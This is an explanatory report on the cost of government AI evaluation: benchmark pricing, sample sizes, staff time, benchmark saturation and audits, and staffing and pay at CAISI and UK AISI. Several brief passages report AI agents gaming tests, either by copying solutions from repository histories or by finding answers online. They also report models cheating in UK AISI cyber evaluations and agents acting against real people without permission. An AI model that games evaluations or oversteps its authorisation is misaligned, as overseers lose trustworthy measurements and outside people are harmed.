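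METR (2026) notes that a single score is adequate when more spending barely changes it. When the score keeps rising with spending, the evaluator needs to report it at several spending levels. This adds relatively little to the total cost, because the largest budget accounts for most of it. Separate attempts at one task with limits of $10, $100 and $1,000 cost at most $1,110, which is 11 per cent more than the maximum for the $1,000 attempt alone.

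An evaluator could save that 11 per cent by recording the agent's progress at $10 and $100 during the long attempt. METR warns that the results may differ, because an agent told it has a large budget may work differently from the start. Because of the pricing error in FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's budget display showed about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300, so the model may have paced itself too slowly.

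Evaluators can also spend less on some tasks than on others. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Why testing new models gets more expensive as AI gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the price of running benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

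Running the best model can cost more even as the price of computation falls, because better scores require larger models and much more reasoning. In an example from the paper, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so running the best model costs ten times as much as before.

An evaluator of new models mostly faces the rising cost, because it must examine the most capable systems soon after, or even before, their release and cannot wait a year for the price to fall. It also has to test them at high effort to find out what they can do. If a test costs $20,000 today, then at the rates in *The Price of Progress*, running it on next year's best model would cost between $60,000 and $360,000. Using the same test next year only to check whether cheaper models had caught up with today's best would cost $2,000 to $4,000.

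These rates are too uncertain for budgeting several years ahead. The rising trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the data behind the falling trend are also compatible with no fall. Across all models in the study, not only the best, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

Prices have both risen and fallen in 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost about 60 per cent more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but about 60 per cent less than Claude Fable 5.1 for the same score. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17 per cent lower cost. Costs on a fixed set of tasks may therefore be rising more slowly than before. An evaluator's costs can still rise quickly if it replaces short tasks with ones that take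 an agent days.

At any one time, the cost still varies widely by model and effort setting. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis spent about $4,800 running its whole index on Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 at medium effort got the same score for about $1,200, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for about $900. A business could choose the cheapest of the three, but a government institute that wants to know the risks of each model has to pay to evaluate all of them.

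### How many tasks and repeats are enough?

A model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If each of n independent tasks gets one attempt and the model solves a share p of them, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 50 per cent on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the standard error takes 400 tasks, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 points, although giving both models the same tasks usually reduces it.

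Repeating the same tasks is a weaker remedy because it averages out luck within a task, such as an agent choosing a bad approach on one attempt, but not differences between tasks. Repeats add nothing if a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, but they are as useful as new tasks if every task is a coin flip. The table assumes a case in between, with differences between tasks accounting for 60 per cent of the variance and luck for 40 per cent. It also assumes that each attempt costs $7, close to the $7.09 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent.

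| Design | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these exact tasks | Computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 tasks, one attempt each | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | $700 |
| 100 tasks, five attempts each | 4.1 points | 1.4 points | $3,500 |
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | $2,800 |

Running 400 tasks once gives a better general estimate than running 100 tasks five times, and costs less. But building the extra 300 tasks would cost about $1.3 million, at the $4,300 per task in the earlier worked example. Repeats are therefore often the practical choice, especially if the aim is to compare two models on exactly the same tasks.

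Running each task several times also measures reliability, which a single attempt cannot. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60 per cent on single attempts to 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had had a 60 per cent chance on every task, the second figure would have been below 2 per cent, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only rarely. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would have cost about $320,000.

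FrontierMath Erdős shows the same unevenness. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Models that solved none of the 68 conjectures in one attempt each could still have a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent. The uncertainty is even greater because some conjectures are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, a type of number set, and a single insight might solve several of them.

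Repeating a faulty test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, paid for runs on TAU-bench, an airline customer-service benchmark, and then discovered that one scaffold included real test tasks among its worked examples.

Running fewer tasks can save money when the aim is only to rank models. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing for some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the rankings. For agents, the best comparable method achieves a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times. It selects tasks solved in 30 to 70 per cent of earlier attempts, so it is less suitable for finding dangerous abilities that most models lack.

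### Staff time

Elicitation and transcript reading need people who understand both the software and the subject. UK AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and an account of how it analyses transcripts, both listed in its *Science of Evaluations* series. Few published figures show how many hours this work takes, so any estimate must rely on assumptions.

Reading every transcript soon becomes impractical. Reading all 21,730 transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would take about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each. At the $125 an hour used in the earlier example, that would cost about $450,000, more than ten times the computing bill. Reading 5 per cent of them would cost about $23,000.

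Kapoor and colleagues instead had a language model search transcripts from three benchmarks for specific problems, and checked a sample by hand. In roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In eight cases, an agent had found the correct answer online. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have missed both problems.

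Engineers also have to set up the software and keep it working. Before the team built its shared system, preparing one benchmark could take one person a week, or $5,000 at the same hourly rate. Developers sometimes change their interfaces without warning. For example, OpenAI removed an option from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds.

The next table combines computing and staff costs for one new model. The question set has 600 questions, and each attempt at a question costs $0.20, enough for 4,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra. Staff spend one week on the question set and four weeks on elicitation for each of the two agent suites. They then read 100 transcripts from the short tasks, which take 15 minutes each, and all 150 from the long tasks, which take an hour each.

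| | Question set | Short agent tasks | Long agent tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks × repeats | 600 × 5 | 200 × 5 | 50 × 3 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $7 | $300 |
| Computing | $600 | $7,000 | $45,000 |
| Staff hours | 40 | 185 | 310 |
| Staff cost | $5,000 | $23,125 | $38,750 |
| **Total** | **$5,600** | **$30,125** | **$83,750** |

Running all three would cost about $120,000 per model, or $1.2 million for ten models a year, excluding the cost of tokens used for elicitation. Computing accounts for about a tenth of the cost of the question set but more than half the cost of the long tasks. If the evaluator raised the limit on long tasks tenfold, at the low end of UK AISI's range, and the model used it all, the computing cost for that suite would rise to $450,000.

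### Costs that don't appear in the budget

A programme's accounts may include very little of the cost of this computing. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release. If a developer provides access for free, an evaluation that would cost $50,000 at list prices may appear in the accounts only as staff time. The programme then depends on the developer's continued cooperation, and would need a much larger budget if the developer began to charge.

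OpenAI gave the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team credits for testing its models, so the project's $40,000 is the value of the computing, and the team may have spent less in cash. A group without credits would need to budget for the full amount.

An institute can avoid token charges by running open-weight models itself on a public supercomputer. The processor time still has a value, because other researchers could have used it. At $2.50 per hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for Nvidia's H100 processor, 30 days of continuous use of eight processors would be worth $14,400. An institute with priority access to a national supercomputer, as UK AISI has, may never be charged for that time.

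To compare programmes fairly, analysts would need the number of tokens and processor hours each one used, whoever paid for them, so that they could apply the same prices to all. If an unreleased model has no list price, an evaluator who records the tokens used can work out the cost later, as Epoch AI did for GPT-6 Astra.

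## What does it cost to keep a benchmark usable?

Keeping a benchmark usable mostly means replacing it, and even the better recent benchmarks have needed replacing after one or two years. Audits and repairs also cost money, but usually less than new tasks.

A benchmark can lose its value through saturation, contamination or faulty items. A saturated benchmark needs harder tasks, and a contaminated one needs questions that models can't have seen. Faulty items have wrong reference answers, unclear instructions or scoring programs that reject correct work, and finding them requires an audit. These problems can hide one another, because faulty items lower scores and contamination raises them. A saturated benchmark with faulty items, for example, may still seem to have room for improvement.

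### How long recent benchmarks lasted

In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. Of the five well-known benchmarks in the table, only MMLU lasted longer than that.

| Benchmark | Period of use | Useful life | Main problem |
|---|---|---:|---|
| MMLU | 2020 to 2024 | About 4 years | Saturation |
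| GPQA | Late 2023 to winter 2025 | About 2 years | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 months | Contamination and faulty items |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 months | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Pro, as OpenAI's recommended coding test | February to July 2026 | 5 months | Faulty items |

The end dates are partly a matter of judgement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent on MMLU since 2024. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly.

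FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them at launch. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The corrected set has 41 private problems, so that score is equivalent to 40 correct answers. The corrections explain little of the rise. Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the original 50 problems, but even if all 19 had been impossible to solve, the best model at launch would have scored only about 8 per cent on the other 31.

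Some hard benchmarks last longer. According to Lee, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4 per cent at its release in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent in April 2026, which still left plenty of room for improvement.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 of them highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

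R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable, and the team counted 0.7 or more as high. They calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top models score 92 and 89 per cent on a 400-question benchmark, the index is 0.90 with the square root but only 0.12 with the full number. When the team tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

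Age made a smaller difference than the cases above might suggest. About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, the sample included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so it probably left out those that people had abandoned early.

### Harder tasks

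To extend its task suite instead of starting again, METR had to revise old tasks and retest models as well as add new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that an update in January 2026 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR had thus removed or changed 40 per cent of the original tasks within ten months. Some had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others let a model score highly without doing the work. METR also reran 14 models so that their results would be comparable, but it could not rerun every older model because developers had withdrawn some of them.

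The update more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but models soon caught up. In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

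The choice of statistical method also matters more with so few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to its model that lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent.

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, even if nobody failed. It would also be hard to find experienced programmers who could take a month away from their jobs. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

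Staff time may cost even more. A commenter who seems to have inside knowledge wrote under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR's existing baselines took "several researcher-years" of work. At the $250,000 per FTE assumed earlier, three researcher-years would cost $750,000, several times the estimated payments to the participants.

UK AISI has had the same problem with its cybersecurity tests. One of its network ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, when it published its GPT-5.5 results soon afterwards. A newer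 version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower within weeks.

UK AISI limits each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit costs nothing and lets evaluators compare models over time, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could do. UK AISI is therefore also building new ranges and adding active defences to make the tests harder.

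### Secret or refreshed questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from public projects, so both the problems and their solutions were online. OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorised material (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's text and solution when given only its identification number.

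Checking the whole benchmark for contamination takes fairly few resources, at most 22,500 turns. Replacing the contaminated tasks takes much more. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks privately, which it calls "resource-intensive".

Models can also find answers during a test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An evaluator can prevent this by deleting the histories, which takes some engineering time but no new tasks.

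### Audits

A benchmark still needs later audits even if it was carefully reviewed at the start. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, making about 5,100 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100 an hour, the total cost would have been about $510,000. At least six engineers later examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

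OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be faulty, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16 per cent of the 500. A model that relied on ability alone would therefore have struggled to score much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark was much closer to saturation than it looked.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200.

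Assuming again that each review takes one hour and costs $100, the engineers' work would have cost $143,000. Reviewing all 731 tasks in the same way would have cost about $366,000, so the filter saved more than half. But the engineers did not check the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those may be faulty too. In a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who says he checked the whole set reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. His count leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so it doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. He reported the problems to the maintainers and got no reply, which suggests that nobody had set aside time for upkeep.

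Expert authors make mistakes as well. Epoch AI initially had reviewers recheck a random sample of FrontierMath problems, and they found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

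A quick review of a problem costs little but may miss errors that only appear when someone solves it. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. At five hours each and $100 an hour, solving all 350 again would cost $175,000, not far below the lower estimate of what the original 300 cost to write. AI can reduce this cost by finding suspicious problems for people to check. Epoch AI's experience suggests that a new audit is worthwhile when models become much better at the subject.

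### The annual cost

The yearly cost of one benchmark is:

annual cost = (D ÷ L) + U

A benchmark's annual cost is its development cost divided by its useful life in years, plus annual upkeep, which includes audits, repairs, fresh questions and repeat runs of older models. A $1 million benchmark costs about $0.86 million a year if it lasts 14 months and $0.2 million if it lasts five years, before upkeep. A government that expected the benchmark to last five years, when it lasted only 14 months, would have budgeted less than a quarter of the money it needed each year for development.

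Upkeep of $150,000 a year would raise the two totals to about $1.01 million and $0.35 million. Upkeep can save money if it makes a benchmark last longer. Extending the life of the $1 million benchmark from 14 months to two years would cut its annual development cost to $0.5 million, so the programme could spend up to about $357,000 a year on upkeep and still break even. Extending a five-year life to six years would save only $33,000 a year.

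Correcting a benchmark does not always keep it usable for much longer. Epoch AI released the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026 and declared it saturated three months later. The corrections made the final scores more reliable but did little to delay the need for harder problems.

A programme can also save money by abandoning weak ideas early. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recommends testing a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. Otherwise, a benchmark that takes six months to build may be saturated by the time it is ready. His colleague Tom Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles the speed of his own development work, though he is very unsure. If this speed-up halved the development cost, a benchmark that stayed usable for 14 months would cost $0.43 million a year, assuming its replacement was no harder to build.

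### Can governments make tests that last longer?

Private test sets protect only against contamination, and only partly. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, but models still became good enough to solve them. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can spot errors. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. A private set is still worth paying for because a high score on it is more likely to reflect ability, but a government should not assume that the set will last five years.

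Developers can use generated or scalable tasks to raise a benchmark's difficulty without writing every question by hand. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the program. Developers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program, and they can use the original program's outputs as the correct answers for scoring.

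Models had nevertheless solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release. Adamczewski reported success on a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks to recreate. Larger programs could make the benchmark hard again, but attempts at the hardest tasks already used hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Scalable tasks therefore cost somewhat less to write but more to run. They also cover a narrow kind of work, because few real projects come with such an exact specification.

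Reusable environments probably offer governments the best value. UK AISI can add defences or further steps to a simulated network without rebuilding everything, and it can use the same evaluation software, Inspect, for many tests. METR also adopted Inspect, replacing its own system. The environments still need maintenance. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. In October, after agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without permission, it described security changes to its test environment.

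A saturated test can also remain useful if its purpose is to detect a dangerous ability. Once a model completes The Last Ones, the government knows that the model can carry out an attack of that kind on a small, undefended network. The government doesn't need a harder test for that, and it can use the same range to find out when other models reach the threshold. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, since UK AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

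Flaws in the test can make the result wrong, however. A model may pass because it cheated or had already seen the solution, and a faulty scoring program may fail a model that has the ability. The Last Ones also can't show whether a model could defeat an active defence. A programme can keep using such a test after it stops separating the leading models, but by then it needs a harder one ready to detect when they cross the next threshold.

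## What staff does the work need, and can governments hire them?

Replacing tests every year or two requires permanent staff, many of whom AI companies also want to hire. The UK has still recruited more than 100 technical staff. The US centre is much smaller, and a shortage of posts and unstable working conditions seem to hold it back at least as much as low pay does.

### What the staff do

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks Congress to fund 34 more posts at CAISI and gives a title and salary for each. The table sorts these posts by type of work.

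| Role | Main work | Posts requested |
|---|---|---:|
| Evaluation engineers | Build and maintain test software, run models, find the best scaffolding | 12 |
| Evaluation scientists and statisticians | Check that a test measures what it should, choose sample sizes, calculate uncertainty | 7 |
| Machine-learning researchers | Devise new kinds of test, track how fast models improve | 5 |
| Cyber specialists | Attack systems by hand and with models, judge how serious a model's attack would be | 2 |
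| Chemistry and biology specialists | Write and review questions, interpret dangerous results | 2 |
| Standards negotiators | Draft guidance and argue for it in committees | 1 |
| Operations and support | Manage projects, contracts and budgets | 5 |
| Security staff | Protect classified rooms, unreleased models and test networks | 0 |

The sorting is approximate because many of the titles are vague. According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, for example, "IT specialist" is also the official title of CAISI's AI research scientists. CAISI may still have security staff despite the zero in that category, because the request covers only extra posts and NIST pays many support staff from an overhead account that its programmes share.

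Engineers are the largest group, and a programme needs them permanently. In its estimate of what CAISI needs, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) instead expects most of the engineering to come early. It reasons that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers can then move on to running evaluations. That pattern is unlikely because recent benchmarks have been useful only for a short time, so engineers who finish one set of tests will usually have to start on the next.

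The request includes few subject specialists, and no job title clearly refers to biology, although NIST cites chemical and biological threats as one reason for the expansion. CAISI can borrow some of this expertise. IFP expects the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy to help develop tests involving weapons of mass destruction. The centre still needs enough knowledge of its own to understand the results. Its chemistry and biology team evaluates how well models predict and design biological molecules, and *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists computational and structural biologists among the experts the centre was seeking.

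Standards negotiators need different skills. When NIST advertised for a computer scientist to write AI guidelines, it asked for someone who could manage documents throughout their life cycle, negotiate technical issues and present ideas persuasively. Only one of the 34 posts is clearly for this kind of work, though it makes up much of CAISI's mandate. The rest of NIST can fill part of the gap, since more than 400 of its technical staff sit on over 1,600 standards committees. But few of those committees deal with AI, and an expert in another field can't easily defend the details of an AI test.

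Five of the 34 posts are for support staff, or one for every 5.8 technical staff. IFP uses a ratio of one for every six to ten, which it considers similar to the ratios at UK AISI and METR.

The hours in the earlier worked examples give a rough minimum for the technical work. Testing ten models a year on the three suites would take 5,350 staff hours, or 2.7 FTE. Building four new agent suites a year would take another 8,800 staff hours, or 4.4 FTE. In theory, seven people could do this if outside experts wrote the tasks. But seven people are unlikely to include good engineers, a statistician, and specialists in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and they would have no time for research, standards or briefing ministers. A programme's size therefore depends heavily on how many subjects it covers. In a very small team, one resignation can end work on a subject.

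### How large the teams are

The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2026. At IFP's ratios, it would need another 10 to 17 support staff. It also has policy and strategy teams.

NIST's budget lists 67 full-time equivalent staff for all of the agency's AI work in the 2025 financial year, with 82 planned for 2026 and 111 requested for 2027. These figures include projects outside CAISI, and the budget doesn't list CAISI's staff separately. NIST's AI work as a whole has fewer people than the technical side of the UK institute.

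A rough estimate is that the centre alone has 15 to 40 full-time-equivalent staff. The lower figure is the number its $10 million a year would support at the same staffing per dollar as NIST's AI work in general. The upper figure is the number it would support if the centre spent all of it on staff at $250,000 each. Neither includes people paid by other agencies or from the centre's one-off funding. By this estimate, the UK institute has 2.5 to 7 times as many technical staff as the US centre has total staff.

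The centre divides these people among six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. Each team therefore has between two and seven people on average.

### What governments pay

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The maximum was the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the main US federal pay scale, the General Schedule. CAISI offered a slightly higher range, up to $197,200, in an advert for a similar job, which closed in February 2026, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*.

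Most new staff would earn much less than the legal limit. Budgeted salaries are $169,279 for ten of the 34 requested posts, $143,913 for 21 and $77,771 for three administrative posts, an average of about $146,000. CAISI could raise some salaries without reaching the limit, but it would have to get more money or hire fewer people.

The same range applied whether the research scientist worked in Washington or San Francisco, where many AI companies have their headquarters. These companies can also offer shares, which a government can't. IFP concludes that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the GS-15 maximum to compete with industry. For a less senior role, FrontierMath project lead, Epoch AI reportedly offered $200,000, which is close to the federal maximum. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it suggests that government can compete with at least some non-profits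 for mid-level staff.

The main obstacle to matching industry pay for a few senior people is the legal limit on federal pay, since the extra cost would be small compared with the rest of the work. Paying five team leaders $100,000 a year more than the federal maximum would cost $685,000 a year, including benefits at the 37 per cent of salary in CAISI's request. By comparison, raising the token limit tenfold on the long agent tasks in the earlier example would cost $405,000 for a single model.

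### Ways around the limits

The US government has several ways to make hiring easier, but most of them raise speed or numbers instead of pay.

CAISI has advertised jobs under direct-hire authority, which NIST can use for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Under this authority, the agency doesn't have to rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans, so it can make offers sooner. NIST also has its own pay system, with broad bands linked to performance, which gives managers more freedom in setting starting salaries. However, the advertised maximum was still the same as for GS-15.

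NIST can pay senior scientists more than the GS-15 maximum. IFP points to the ST and SL categories, which cover scientific and other senior specialists outside the normal grades. NIST's budget gives an average of about $290,000 for "scientific and professional" staff in 2026. That figure probably includes benefits, which NIST puts at 35 per cent of salary, so the average salary would be about $215,000. This is only 9 per cent above the GS-15 maximum, which may be too little to attract someone with a much larger offer from a company.

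**Secondments.** Agencies can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and other public bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. They can also lend staff to one another, sometimes without repayment. A borrowed specialist may keep a salary that the host could not offer. IFP regards these arrangements as stopgaps that would not be enough even for a small version of CAISI. The lender may also want its specialist back just when the host needs them most, such as when a new model raises the same concerns at both agencies.

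**Fellowships and associates.** CAISI's applied systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, which offers fellowships and takes applications in February and August. Under another scheme, PREP, universities supply researchers to work with NIST. One PREP post, on voluntary standards, paid $60,000 to $120,000 a year, according to NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*. These schemes bring in early-career researchers for less than most CAISI salaries, but they don't help much with finding someone to lead a cyber team.

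**Contractors.** The request for CAISI includes about $5.1 million for research contracts and other services from outside government, almost exactly as much as for the new staff's pay and benefits. Contractors can charge market rates, and a programme can hire a rare specialist for a few weeks. An outside company can also take on most of a project, as Scale AI did with DualChem.

When contractors do the work, someone in government still has to specify it and judge whether it is good enough. If only the contractor's staff understand a test, the agency will have to go back to them whenever the test needs repairs. An agency that uses contractors because it lacks its own experts is therefore likely to pay more for upkeep.

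### What one FTE costs

IFP estimates the all-in cost of one technical FTE at about $350,000. It starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover other costs. IFP based the multiplier on NIST's budget documents for the 2025 financial year, from which it calculated that internal operating costs, excluding grants and outside contracts, were 1.78 times salaries.

NIST expected its core metrology programme, which maintains basic measurements such as length and time, to use $371.2 million and 1,113 FTE in the 2026 financial year, or about $334,000 per FTE. This provides a check on the AI programme's figure because the metrology programme is much larger, so one unusual contract has less effect on its average.

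The metrology figure is weak support for IFP's because the two measure different things. The metrology figure includes $136.9 million for grants and outside contracts, and without them the cost falls to $211,000 per FTE. Metrology staff also earn an average of $135,000, far below the salary IFP assumes.

| Basis | Average salary | Cost per FTE, without grants and outside contracts | Cost per FTE, with them |
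|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IFP's estimate | $195,200 | $351,000 | – |
| NIST core metrology, 2026 | $135,000 | $211,000 | $334,000 |
| Requested CAISI expansion, 2027 | $146,000 | $382,000 | $642,000 |

Comparing the ratios of cost to pay is a fairer check. Core metrology's internal costs are 1.74 times the salaries of its full-time permanent staff, very close to IFP's ratio, but only 1.56 times the pay of all its staff, including temporary staff, overtime and bonuses. IFP's salary of $195,200 would therefore give an all-in cost of $304,000 to $351,000, depending on which definition of pay fits the staff concerned.

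The assumed salary affects the estimate more than the multiplier does. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. That figure is a third more than the average salary in NIST's request. At NIST's average, multipliers of 1.56 to 1.8 give an all-in cost of $227,000 to $262,000 per person, which is consistent with the $250,000 in the earlier examples. A budget that assumed $350,000 per person for staff on NIST's average salary would be about 40 per cent too high.

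The CAISI expansion comes to $382,000 per FTE even without grants and contracts, which seems to contradict this. But $150,000 of that is for equipment, communications and utilities, which probably include some of the computing for tests. Without these items, the cost is $232,000 per FTE. An estimate that uses $382,000 per FTE and then adds a separate computing budget could count some computing costs twice.

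A reasonable planning figure is therefore $250,000 per person per year for a team on NIST's current salaries, or $350,000 if most of the team earn the federal maximum. A government with $10 million a year could employ 40 people at the lower rate or 28 at the higher one, with nothing left for contracts or computing.

### Hiring speed and turnover

NIST expected the 34 new posts to provide only 25 FTE in their first year because it assumed that a quarter of the staff time would be lost while it filled them, equivalent to leaving every post empty for three months. Three months is a short time to hire a specialist who needs a security clearance, so the real delay may be longer.

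Unfilled posts were already common. NIST's AI work had 81 positions in the 2025 financial year but used only 67 full-time equivalents (FTE). Part-time staff and people who joined during the year will account for some of the difference.

NIST as a whole also lost positions. The account that funds its research had 2,675 positions in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8 per cent. NIST expected the account's FTE to rise slightly, from 2,218 to 2,281, which suggests that many of the lost positions were already vacant. It also derives the position numbers statistically, so the fall of 225 isn't a count of people who left. AI positions rose from 81 to 93, while the core metrology programme lost 120.

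More AI positions did not guarantee openings at CAISSI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of the centre's six teams was hiring in September 2026, nine months after NIST had called for experts to join. Low pay can't explain this, because even a qualified applicant willing to accept federal pay would have found no permanent post to apply for.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left the centre, but did not say how many. The centre also had no permanent director. The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In a centre with 15 to 40 FTE, three people would be between 8 and 20 per cent of the staff and would account for a larger share of its experience.

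Even without a crisis, fixed terms create steady turnover. CAISI advertised its frontier assessment job as an appointment it could extend for up to four years. If everyone stayed for four years, a 40-person team would replace ten people a year. It would lose 2.5 FTE if each post were empty for three months. If people stayed for only two years, it would replace 20 a year and lose 5 FTE. These estimates exclude the time new staff need to learn the work.

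### Can mission and access make up for lower pay?

The UK provides the best evidence that governments can hire the staff they need. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute offers staff early access to unreleased models, priority use of national supercomputers and direct contact with ministers, which few academic or non-profit jobs combine.

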